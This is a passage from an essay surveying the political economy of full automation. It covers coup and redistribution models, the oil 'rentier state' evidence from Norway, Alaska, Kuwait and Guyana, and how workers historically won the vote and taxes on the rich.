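In an extension of the model, the country starts as a democracy. Workers are the majority and vote for the highest tax that the government can collect. Owners can accept this, or stage a coup and pay for repression. As capital accumulates, a coup becomes attractive at lower and lower tax rates. With very large amounts of capital, owners prefer a coup if the tax exceeds

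1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)

The expression is the same as before because owners again compare a tax with the cost and risk of repression. With a 5% risk of failure, the threshold is 43% (1 − 0.95 × 0.60) if repression costs 40%, and 14.5% if it costs 10%.

Voters could hardly adopt socialist policies within these limits. A tax that shared out more than half of capital income would be safe from a coup only if repression cost more than 47% of output. For the 80% tax that the median voter chose in the earlier example, repression would have to cost about 79% of output. Even the 45.4% tax in Atolia and colleagues' model is just above the higher of the two thresholds.

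Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the tax a democracy can collect may be limited because owners can hide capital or move it abroad. If the limit is low enough, democracy survives because it can't take enough from owners to give them a reason for a coup.

The voters in this model are also short-sighted, choosing the highest possible tax even when it will end their democracy. Voters who saw the danger might keep the tax just below the level that would trigger a coup, so that the threat limited redistribution without ending elections. But owners would have to believe that this restraint would last. This is the commitment problem from Acemoglu and Robinson's theory with the roles reversed, since the majority now cannot easily make a binding promise.

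### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that workers have to guess whether enough others will join them, while owners can act together without difficulty. But in a real coup, owners would also have to take risks for one another, and each would prefer to let others take them. This would be less of an obstacle if a few companies owned most of the capital.

Workers in the model own nothing, whereas most Americans own at least a few shares. Small holdings would make little difference in the model. If every worker had 15% of the average holding and would lose it by joining a revolt, the regime's chance of surviving under full automation, with a threat of 4 and neither redistribution nor repression, would rise from zero to about 4%. Much wider ownership would matter more, because people would have more to lose and owners would be too numerous to form a separate side.

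Owners in the model also have no scruples and face no legal penalties. If they were willing to give up 30% of their income to avoid living under a dictatorship of their own making, they would accept a tax of up to 40%, instead of 14.5%, when repression costs 10% of output. Even that tax would fall short of a socialist policy.

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the security forces are willing to suppress protests, and attribute the fixed cost of repression mainly to training and keeping those forces. But soldiers who are workers themselves may refuse. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that AI could remove this difficulty and also make repression cheaper, which would strengthen their conclusion. Boix, in a chapter on AI and democracy, also expects AI to strengthen states' ability to monitor and repress people.

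The model's most important omission is probably influence short of a coup. As Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out lobbying, campaign contributions and other ways of capturing a democracy. If owners can keep taxes low by these means, they don't need to overthrow the government. So the model may overstate the danger to elections, but it may be about right on the chances of socialist policies, or even overstate them.

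### Whether owners need customers

A common reply is that owners would share their income out of self-interest, because they need customers who can afford what their machines make. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, works out when this is true.

In this model, people buy goods in order of need, one unit of each, until their money runs out. For each good, one owner controls a mass-production technology that needs skilled staff. When AI replaces the skilled staff, the middle class disappears and everyone has the same low income from unskilled work. Makers of necessities still sell to the whole population, but makers of more sophisticated goods lose their market unless the government taxes profits and pays out a basic income.

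Suppose everyone earns 10 from unskilled work, and each good sells for 1 and costs 0.5 to make. Without a tax, people buy the first ten goods. With a profit tax of one third, shared equally, they can buy twelve. The maker of the twelfth good wants exactly this tax, since a lower one would leave people unable to afford the twelfth good and a higher one would take more of the profit. The makers of the first ten goods want no tax.

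If the maker of the twelfth good decides policy, there will be a basic income. Suppose instead that owners compete for influence by offering politicians money. Without the tax, profits come to 5 per person, all of which goes to the makers of necessities. With the tax, total profits after tax are only 4, so the owners who lose from it can outbid those who gain. Saint-Paul shows that this holds generally in the model and that lobbying drives redistribution to zero. Owners as a group do not profit by giving people money to spend on their products, although some owners profit when others fund their customers' purchases.

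The exception is when popular pressure makes high taxes unavoidable once AI is in use. The makers of necessities would then rather block AI and keep paying their skilled staff, so the prospect of redistribution could delay the automation expected to lead to it.

People in this model still have unskilled jobs, so it does not describe full automation. Full automation would probably weaken the argument about customers even further. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay posted on an online forum, describes a scenario in which about 10,000 people own all the AI and robots. These owners could trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves.

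### Votes and the state's force

The essay's title comes from Adam Smith, who wrote that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. Its author thinks a basic income funded by a tax on capital, as Sam Altman has proposed, would depend on benevolence, because people without useful work would have no leverage. In the author's view, nobody would care if they went on strike, and a robot army would not hesitate to shoot them.

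In the discussion below the essay, a commenter objects that states collect taxes by threat of force, not through the benevolence of companies, and that in a democracy the voters formally control the state. Owners also depend on the state, since nearly all they have is a legal title and the expectation that the police and courts will uphold it. If AI systems reliably follow orders, formal authority might matter more than it does now, because fewer people could ignore it. The commenter doubts that American democracy has survived mainly because the labour share is 60% instead of zero.

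The essay's author replies that institutions would survive for a while out of inertia, until those in power gradually discovered what they could get away with. Another participant points out that nobody can now build a private army without involving many people, any of whom might inform the authorities, whereas one person could command an army of machines without that risk. The commenter accepts part of this, agreeing that the need to involve many people is an important check on governments and that formal rules would have to replace it.

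Under Acemoglu and colleagues' formula, if repression costs 10% of output and a coup fails 5% of the time, owners will tolerate a tax of only 14.5%. If an elected government controls the automated forces and a coup fails half of the time, they will tolerate 55%. For an 80% tax to be safe, a coup would have to fail about 78% of the time. Voters could therefore have considerable power in an economy that did not need their work, provided that their elected government controlled the automated forces. Legal control of those forces would have to be secure before armies and police were fully automated, and it would have to bind generals and presidents as well as owners. Oil states, whose governments also depend little on their people's work, are the closest existing comparison.

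### The capacity to disrupt

Trammell and Patel answer Garfinkel differently, arguing that real power may come from being necessary for production or from being able to destroy. People could therefore keep some power even after production no longer needs them. AI might spread the ability to destroy widely, for example by helping people to engineer biological weapons. They imagine a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay $100,000 a year. This threat would be illegal now, but they regard its illegality as a political matter, not a technological one.

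As it stands, people's ability to destroy is a weak reason to expect redistribution. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a stronger threat makes owners more likely to choose repression, because buying peace becomes more expensive. Disruption helps people only if repression cannot prevent it, and such a danger would give any government, elected or not, a strong reason to watch everyone closely. The ability to destroy is also not limited to majorities, so a small group with a virus could make demands that most voters oppose.

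Trammell and Patel suggest that a society that no longer needed its people's work could deliberately give them enough power to demand a say in how it makes laws and divides resources. They compare political power to physical fitness, which used to come from physical work and now comes from going to the gym. They do not want people to hold the world to ransom. The only way they describe of giving people this power is to spread the ownership of capital.

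*The benevolence of the butcher* suggests giving everyone a piece of a cryptographic key and having AI systems carry out an order only if it was encoded with those pieces. The author does not know how to build this so that thousands or millions of people acting together could block an order but no individual could freeze the whole country. The system would also have to be in place from the beginning, while people still had other ways to insist on it.

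## States that do not depend on their people's work: the evidence from oil

Some governments already live largely on income that their people's work does not produce. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on rents, which are income from controlling something scarce, such as an oil field. These governments have little need to tax wages. Drago and Laine (2025) predict in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI will put governments everywhere, and large companies, in a similar position.

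### The argument for an intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxes or profits, and affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening to revolt. A state that taxes wages earns more when its citizens are skilled and healthy, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. A company short of engineers offers them high pay and free meals. People who become richer this way can demand more, including things that cost the state money.

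Oil weakens this loop because a government funded by oil earns nothing extra by educating its people. It needs only enough workers and roads to get the oil to port. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on a larger scale. Companies would earn their profits from AI systems instead of staff, and governments would tax those companies instead of wages. Neither would get a return on schools, salaries or benefits for the unemployed, so by default neither would pay for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) also makes the comparison with rentier states, because governments would no longer need their citizens' taxes.

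One way to watch for this is to track where governments get their revenue. In 2022 taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, according to The Intelligence Curse. If the share from company taxes in rich countries rises towards those levels, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse is taking hold. They expect it to be stronger than the oil curse, because AI does not run out and because oil states still need people to staff their armies and offices.

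The argument is most convincing about the first reason for looking after people. But a government that voters can dismiss still has the second reason, even if its citizens never repay what it spends on them. Rich democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never work again. Drago and Laine reply that people without money struggle to make demands, and that a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind its competitors. They concede that the pull of incentives is "not absolute", though they expect it to shape societies in the long run. For a democracy, then, the argument depends on whether voters can still influence the government once it no longer needs their taxes.

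Drago and Laine describe two ways to escape the curse. A country can diversify its economy so that the state needs its people again, but full automation would rule this out. The second way is to have strong institutions before the windfall arrives. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest bureaucracy and working courts. Drago and Laine think few countries could follow Norway's example, but that democracy is probably necessary for any escape. They propose building technology that protects against AI catastrophes, putting AI in the hands of individuals, and strengthening democratic institutions.

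Autocrats sometimes share oil money too. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year and an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept the money. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom The Intelligence Curse quotes for these figures, explain the difference by the threats each ruler faced, arguing that rulers build a welfare state when they fear revolt and otherwise keep the money.

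This matches the choice between buying peace and paying for repression in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. It also shows that a state's independence from its people's work does not alone determine how it treats them. Drago and Laine find Oman's example only slightly reassuring, because a ruler who shares out of fear can stop when he is no longer afraid, and AI surveillance and autonomous drones could remove that fear.

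### Does oil hinder democracy?

The best-known early test, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and tested whether its oil exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score five years later, controlling for income, the country's earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and OECD membership. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where oil exports were about 45% of GDP, scored about 1.5 points lower as a result.

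Oil harmed democracy more in poor countries. Ross considered a country of 20 million people that starts to export $10 billion of oil a year. Its predicted democracy score fell by 0.93 points if its initial income was $800 per person, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Exports of food and other crops, which employ more people and leave less profit for the state to take, did not harm democracy in this way.

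Ross also considered how oil might hinder democracy. It might let governments keep taxes low and hand out favours, so that people demand less say. It might pay for police and soldiers. Or it might produce growth without the education and urban jobs that tend to come before democracy. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes were more democratic, and taking this into account reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. But Ross's measure combined taxes on people with taxes on companies, so it can't show what happens when a government taxes companies instead of people, which is the change Drago and Laine worry about.

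In comparisons between countries, other differences can be mistaken for the effect of oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, might have been a monarchy even without oil. Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data from 1800 to 2006 to follow countries from before their resource wealth to long after it. They plotted the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As reliance rose, democracy tended to fall in only eight of them, tended to rise in 19, and showed no clear pattern in 26. They also ran statistical tests on up to 163 countries, controlling for each country's fixed characteristics, and found no sign that oil reduced democracy.

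Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data. They objected that oil can hold a country back even as it becomes more democratic, so oil states should be compared with other states over the same years. They also pointed out that countries produced very little oil for most of the two centuries. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person until 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. When they split the data around 1980, they found that oil states and other states had very different chances of moving to democracy in the later years.

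| Period | Who counts as an oil producer | Yearly chance of a move to democracy: other countries | Yearly chance: oil producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | Over $100 per person | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | Over $100 per person | 3.70% | 1.56% |
| 1940–1980 | Over $500 per person | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | Over $500 per person | 3.51% | 0.74% |

Over 22 years, a chance of 3.70% a year compounds to about 56%, and a chance of 1.56% a year to about 29%.

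Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a change in who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s a few Western companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s governments renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets, and one study that Andersen and Ross cite found that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Autocrats with that much money could resist the wave of democratisation that followed. Andersen and Ross admit they cannot prove this, because there are no good data on nationalisation.

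If they are right, state takeovers of oil made it harder for people to remove their rulers. That is awkward for supporters of public ownership, because the state had taken over the country's most valuable capital, as a socialist might want. But few of these governments were accountable to voters when they took the oil.

The effect is also modest. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, with the break at 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years. With the break at 1984, the drop was 4.7 points. They think both figures are too low, because the models include democracies, where other studies find no average effect.

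The dispute has continued. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, tried several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect of oil. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the literature and concluded that there was robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

Measurement error may also explain part of the disagreement. Comparing a country only with itself removes the large, lasting differences between countries and leaves small yearly changes, which are measured less reliably, so a real effect can look like zero. Rosenberg (2026), in *Reliable Panel Regression*, gives an example in which a measure that is 90% reliable overall recovers only 60% of the true effect when used this way. Rosenberg lists oil rents among the measures at risk, so Haber and Menaldo's finding of no effect may be weaker evidence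 than it looks. But this does not show that the effect is real. When Rosenberg applied the same reasoning to several published results, it was often impossible to tell from the data whether measurement error had hidden a real effect or the original link had been spurious.

On balance, oil has probably helped autocracies survive since about 1980. Drago and Laine need a stronger finding, because they predict that AI would undermine existing democracies.

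### Democracies that found oil

Few studies bear directly on that prediction, but their results are fairly encouraging. In *Oil discoveries and democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti treated the peak of a country's oil discoveries as an outside shock and examined its effect on the political system. According to Drago and Laine's summary, most countries became less democratic, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes a study of 1,255 leaders in 158 countries from 1950 to 2010, which found that giant oil discoveries made leaders less likely to lose power only where democracy was weak.

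Guyana is a newer and harder case. ExxonMobil found oil off its coast in 2015, and income per person in the country of about 800,000 people has roughly tripled since production began in late 2019. Its democracy was fragile from the start. In 2018 the government lost a vote of no confidence. It then delayed the election for over a year and, after losing, refused for five months to accept the result.

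Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, studied budgets and election records and interviewed 11 politicians, officials and experts. They concluded that oil had not caused the crisis. Guyanese vote largely along ethnic lines, the party with the most votes takes the presidency, and neither main party has a firm record of accepting defeat. They also did not find that the state was using oil money to repress people or put them on its payroll. Police spending grew more slowly than the total budget, and public jobs rose only from 22% of employment in 2017 to 23% in early 2021. The 2021 figure comes from barely a year after oil production began, so it is too early to show much.

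The voters' response to the windfall is perhaps more relevant. In 2019 the government set up a fund with strict limits on spending. The next government rewrote the law in 2021 to raise those limits and raised them again in 2024, when it also announced free university tuition and a one-off cash grant of $1,000. In 2025 a new party that promised ordinary people more of the oil money came second in the general election, although its leader was under American sanctions for bribery.

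Many Guyanese voters were also angry about the contract with the oil companies, which had received about 85.5% of project revenue by 2021. Governments of both parties have refused to renegotiate it because they feared putting off investors. Politicians thus gave voters more of the state's share of the money, which they found much easier than taking a larger share from the companies.

### Kuwait, Norway and Alaska

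Kuwait gives its citizens generous benefits but not much power. It charges no personal income tax, and Swenson and Schmoll put the share of Kuwaiti or Emirati citizens who work in the public sector at 80–90%. In 2011 the emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, then worth about $3,500, and more than a year of free basic food. Kuwaitis have elected a parliament since the 1960s, and it has had more influence than those of neighbouring monarchies. But the emir chooses the government, and in May 2024 he dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

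Kuwaitis have fared better than Drago and Laine's argument would suggest, keeping most of their benefits for decades. But the benefits go mainly to citizens, who are a minority of the population, and the government decides who is a citizen. Since 2024 it has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, leaving their benefits to its discretion.

Norway's state owns the oil under its seabed, taxes the profits from producing it at 78% and holds about two thirds of Equinor, the largest producer. It saves the proceeds in a fund that invests only abroad. In early 2025 the fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, according to The Intelligence Curse. Under a rule that parliament adopted in 2001, governments should on average spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which they estimated at 4% until 2017 and at 3% since then. At 3%, a $1.7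 trillion fund allows them to spend about $51 billion a year, or roughly $9,000 per person. The money goes into the ordinary budget for schools, hospitals and pensions rather than to citizens as a dividend.

In this one industry, Norwegian voters have supported a policy that meets the definition of socialist, since the public receives most of the profit, and they have done so under governments of left and right. The spending rule is only a guideline, and parliament could drop it as easily as Guyana's parliament changed its fund law. Swenson and Schmoll suspect that such rules often result from politicians' willingness to spend carefully rather than cause it.

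Alaska's voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund, and since 1982 the state has paid almost every resident a yearly cash dividend from the fund's earnings. Alaskans defend the dividend strongly. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than four in five voters opposed letting the government spend part of the earnings.

But the constitution protects the fund's capital, not the dividend. When oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 payment, and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled the next year that the legislature must approve the money each year like any other spending. Legislators have fought over the dividend in every budget since. It was $3,284 in 2022, including a supplement for energy costs, and $1,000 in 2025, when the old formula would have given well over $3,000. Alaska has no income tax and no statewide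 sales tax, so legislators who want to fund schools without new taxes have to use the same earnings that fund the dividend. The dividend is popular and has its own fund, but it has still lost much of its value, and the pressure came from other public spending, not from wealthy owners.

The state owns most or all of the oil in Norway, Alaska and Kuwait, so the law on who owns it does not explain why they differ. They differ in who controls the state. Norway and Alaska had elections before they had much oil money, and voters there could decide what to do with it. Kuwait's ruling family already governed when the oil came. Kuwaitis receive far more from the state than Alaskans do but have much less say over it, so payments have not brought political power. If AI follows this pattern, the safety of a public wealth fund would depend on whether voters can still choose who runs it.

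### Where AI differs from oil

In Norway and Alaska, the public owned the oil before companies had built large businesses on it. AI already belongs to private investors, so a public claim would mean taxing, buying or seizing what they own. The nationalisations of the 1970s are a closer precedent, but most of the owners who lost property then were foreign companies with no vote in the country. Many owners of AI companies, including people who hold shares through their pensions, live and vote in the countries that would be taxing them.

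Oil also cannot be moved, which is partly why Norway can tax its producers at 78%, whereas an AI company can build its next data centre in another country. If competition among AI companies pushes prices close to costs, much of the gain will go to the firms and people who use AI, and no government will find one rich source of income to tax or seize. Drago and Laine instead expect a few AI companies to collect rents from the whole economy. Under full automation capital would receive nearly all income in either case, but income spread among many owners might be harder to tax and also harder for any one group to turn into political power.

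The largest gap in the comparison is that oil states still employ many people. About 70% of Norway's state revenue comes from sources other than oil, much of it from taxes on people's work and spending, and a strike by Norwegian workers would still do serious damage. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can share a windfall while it still needs its people, but no oil state shows whether a democracy would keep sharing once it no longer needed them. Kuwait is closer to that situation, but it still relies on people, many of them foreigners, to run its oil fields, hospitals and army. A fully automated autocracy would not need people for any of this work, so its people could fare worse than Kuwaitis do.

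In other ways the evidence from oil may be too gloomy. AI may displace workers first in rich, long-established democracies, and Ross found that oil did the least harm in richer countries. But oil states have had democratic neighbours and trading partners that still needed their own people's work. When Guyana's president would not concede in 2020, the Caribbean Court of Justice ruled against his side, the United States imposed travel bans, and several other governments pressed him to leave. If many countries automated at about the same time, fewer governments might be able to apply such pressure.

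## How workers won votes and taxes on the rich, 1800 to 1950

Factories and armies in Europe and North America needed more and more people's work between 1800 and 1950, whereas most oil states never needed much of it. Over the same period, working people won the vote and governments began to tax the rich heavily. If workers made these gains because others needed them, full automation would remove the cause. We start with Britain, which industrialised first and had labour-saving machines long before most of its workers could vote.

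### The Swing riots and the Poor Law

English farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or separating grain from its husk, by hand. A horse-powered threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-powered one about tenfold. In August 1830 labourers and village craftsmen in Kent began to break these machines. Unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials. These events are known as the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the invented name signed on many threatening letters.

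*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) tests whether threshing machines caused the unrest. Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning the machines, added those listed in farming surveys, and compared 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% in the others.

That comparison could mislead, since farmers who feared riots may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with more clay had fewer machines. Before 1830, these parishes had been no more or less prone to unrest than others. Using only the differences in machine use that soil explains, they estimate that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots between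 1830 and 1832.

This figure probably overstates the effect of a single machine, because the records are very incomplete. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertised one. If the records include about one machine in nine, each recorded machine stands for several others, and the effect of each machine would be closer to 0.7 riots, which is still large for one piece of farm equipment.

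The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest manufacturing towns, where labourers could more easily find other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep. These two results, which Caprettini and Voth treat as suggestive, fit the idea that people riot over machines when they have no other way to make a living. Nearly everyone would be in that position under full automation.

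The government sent army units to put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. The riots may still have slowed mechanization. The 2017 version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology fell for decades in areas where people had rioted, though the published version leaves this out.

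The riots also added to the pressure for political reform, but the labourers did not benefit. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to middle-class men with enough property, which left about four in five men in England and Wales without it. Two years later the new Parliament passed the Poor Law Amendment Act. Until then, many parishes had topped up low wages and supported unemployed labourers in their own homes. Local property owners had paid for this relief, and they used the greater power they had gained from the wider vote to cut it. The new law was meant to restrict help for able-bodied people to workhouses, where conditions were to be worse than those of the poorest labourer outside. Spending on poor relief fell from about £7 million in 1832 to about £4 million in 1837, although cheaper food accounts for part of this.

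### What widened the franchise

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, elites concede the vote when they fear a revolution. Nobody can directly measure how afraid a government was, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions in other countries as a proxy for that fear. A revolution abroad could encourage people at home to attempt one and make their rulers fear that they might succeed. In 1831, soon after a revolution in France, the British prime minister, Lord Grey, told Parliament that the aim of reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

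Aidt and Jensen studied twelve Western European countries from 1820 to 1938. Each additional revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75% higher odds of a major reform that year. For a country with a 4% chance of reform in an ordinary year, this would mean a chance of about 7%. Revolutions had more effect on nearby countries, as one would expect if news of revolutions and fear of them led to the reforms.

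Revolutions came in waves, in 1830, 1848 and 1917–1919, when much else was changing across Europe, which weakens the evidence. Once Aidt and Jensen allow for whatever all the countries had in common in a given year, the test depends almost entirely on whether countries nearer to a revolution reformed more. They did, but the estimate is less certain. Liberal ideas might also have spread more easily between neighbours. Aidt and Jensen tried to allow for this by counting the liberal writers each country had at home and in exile, but this made little difference to the result.

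They also found that revolutions abroad led to less reform where incomes were more unequal. The theory predicts this, because elites in a more unequal country have more to lose if the poor can vote, and so more reason to choose repression. This finding is a bad sign for a fully automated economy, where inequality could be far higher. But it comes from a few countries with Gini coefficients between 0.47 and 0.56, too narrow a range for a confident projection.

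Ansell and Samuels argue instead, in *Inequality and Democratisation*, that the people who pressed for political rights were newly rich or comfortable and feared that a government they did not control would take what they had. Their model has three groups: a landed elite that holds power, a rising middle class that earns most of the income from industry, and a poor majority that plays no active part. The elite can tax the other two groups and spend the money on itself. As industry grows, the middle class has more to lose and becomes more likely to win a rebellion, until the elite prefers to share power.

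This account implies that unequal land ownership hinders democracy but unequal incomes help it, because in a growing economy they are a sign that a new propertied class is emerging. Ansell and Samuels report that data on democratic transitions support both predictions. They contrast Britain in 1867, which had a Gini coefficient of 0.51 and was about to extend the vote, with China in 1880, where the coefficient was only 0.24 because nearly everyone was equally poor. Nobody outside China's elite was rich enough to demand a share of power.

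The two accounts probably explain different reforms. The British reform of 1832 fits Ansell and Samuels's account well, since it gave the vote to property owners and left out the labourers who had rioted. In France, according to *Protest and Social Movements in Modern History (ca. 1800–1900)*, middle-class campaigners for a wider suffrage drove the revolution of 1848. But the British reform of 1867 mainly gave the vote to working men in towns, few of whom had much property to protect. Rising property owners' fears also cannot explain why several governments gave the vote to nearly all men between 1917 and 1919, just after the Russian Revolution and a war fought by conscripts.

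Neither account is reassuring about full automation. People without capital would have no new wealth to protect, and automated police might make revolt hopeless. The rising property owners would be the owners of AI, who can already vote. If they support democracy because it protects their property, they might stop supporting it when a majority votes to take that property.

### What democracy does to taxes and inequality

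Reformers and their opponents both expected poor voters to tax the rich. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues tested this in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (2013), using data on up to 184 countries from 1960 to 2010. They compared each country before and after it gained or lost democracy, allowing for worldwide trends.

Becoming a democracy raised tax revenue as a share of GDP by about 12% within five years and 16% in the long run. These are proportional increases, so a country that had collected 16% of GDP in tax would eventually collect about 18.5%. Revenue rose slowly and peaked about 15 years after the change. More children also went to secondary school.

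The effect on inequality was much less clear. In one typical estimate, democracy lowered the Gini coefficient for incomes after tax by about 0.02 at first and 0.03 in the long run, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect. Data on inequality are poor, which may hide a real effect. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues also suggest reasons why the effect might be small, including lobbying, capital flight and a middle class that votes for its own benefit. They add that democracy can open up careers and businesses to people whom the old regime excluded, some of whom then become much richer than the rest, as happened in South Africa after apartheid.

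An extra 2.5% of GDP in tax can pay for many schools, but it is far from a socialist policy. These countries were not automated, and their voters had wages to protect. Still, the vote alone has usually led to a somewhat bigger state and left most capital income with its owners.

### Mass war and the taxation of the rich

Taxes on the rich rose most during the two world wars. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) tracks the top rate of income tax in twenty countries between 1800 and 2013. This rate applies only to the highest slice of the largest incomes, but it tends to move with what the rich pay overall. Fighting a war with a mass army raised the top rate by 15 to 17 percentage points, while giving all men the vote did not raise it. High inequality did not lead to higher top rates later, although higher top rates tended to come before a fall in inequality.

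British figures that Scheve and Stasavage reproduce show how sudden the change was. The figures measure all taxes, including those on goods, as a percentage of income.

| Yearly income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| £1,000 | 5.2% | 16.9% | 11.8% | 32.2% |
| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% | 39.1% | 68.3% |
| £50,000 | 8.4% | 50.6% | 56.7% | 90.7% |

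In 1913 about 60% of British men could vote, yet someone with an income of £50,000 a year paid only a slightly larger share of it in tax than someone with £100. In 1918 the richer person paid five times the share that the poorer person did. Inheritance taxes in nineteen countries followed the same pattern as income taxes. Because inheritance taxes are fairly easy to collect, this helps rule out the explanation that earlier governments wanted to tax the rich but lacked the officials to do it.

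Scheve and Stasavage think wartime governments taxed the rich heavily because of ideas about fairness rather than a need for money. They found that the governments most desperate for money were not the ones that taxed the rich most. People can argue that everyone should pay the same rate, or that the rich should pay a higher one because they can better afford it, but neither argument has produced very high taxes on its own. A more effective argument has been that the rich should pay more to make up for other ways the state has favoured them. Conscription made this easy to believe, because the state was sending ordinary men to die while owners of capital stayed at home and often profited from the war.

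Canada, for example, began the First World War with volunteers and paid for the war with tariffs, consumption taxes, and debt. As late as April 1917 the finance minister rejected an income tax. In May the government announced conscription, and trade unions and the left demanded the "conscription of wealth". In July the government introduced an income tax. By the autumn election both main parties were using the phrase.

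Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015) quotes a stronger version of this conclusion from the economist Juliana Londoño Vélez, who attributes progressive income tax to "the exigency of war and not of democracy". She counts a war as mass mobilisation if more than 2% of the population served. But Scheve and Stasavage's results suggest that democracy mattered too. In one of their models, mass war raised the top rate by about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and by about 1 point in the others. In another, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. Conscripts may have deserved compensation everywhere, but they could press for it more easily where politicians needed their votes.

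Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, argue that the rich want lower taxes in wartime because they expect to lose property. Using data from up to 18 countries, they conclude that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the resources to prevent it. If they are right, a very rich class of AI owners might defeat even a widely accepted demand for compensation.

It remains uncertain how much fairness explains the rise in taxes on the rich. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, points out that comparing tax rates between countries cannot isolate why war raised them, and instead examines whether British districts that lost more men demanded more progressive taxes. War also strengthened trade unions and gave governments practice in running the economy, either of which could have raised taxes even if ideas about fairness had not changed.

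British voters came closest to choosing socialism just after the mass mobilisation of the Second World War. In 1945 they elected the Labour Party in a landslide. The party openly called itself socialist and promised public ownership of major industries. By 1951 the government had nationalised the Bank of England, coal, railways, electricity, gas and steel, which together made up about a fifth of the economy. Owners received compensation, and there was no coup. The next government sold most of the steel industry back to private investors, and governments from the 1980s onwards sold nearly all the rest.

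Scheve does not expect very high top tax rates to return. In a Stanford News interview, *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, he says that future wars will probably involve drones and professional soldiers, so conscription will no longer provide an argument for taxing the rich. Automation would make that more certain. It might also provide a new argument, if people came to believe that the state had helped AI companies at their expense, for example through subsidies or by letting the companies train on everyone's work without payment. Scheve and Stasavage warn that such arguments "cannot be invented out of thin air", and it is hard to say whether this one would move voters as conscription did.

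### Has equality always needed violence?

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel takes the argument about war much further, claiming that only mass war, violent revolution, state collapse and deadly epidemics have ever reduced inequality by a lot. In Japan, for instance, the richest 1%'s share of income fell from about 20% in 1938 to about 6% in 1945. Scheidel argues that peaceful reform has rarely reduced inequality as much without a violent shock behind it.

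Full automation would stop two of these four levellers from working. Epidemics such as the Black Death reduced inequality by making workers scarce, which raised wages, but survivors would not earn more in an economy that did not need workers. Mass war would no longer reduce inequality if machines did the fighting. That would leave revolution and collapse, which nobody would choose as policies.

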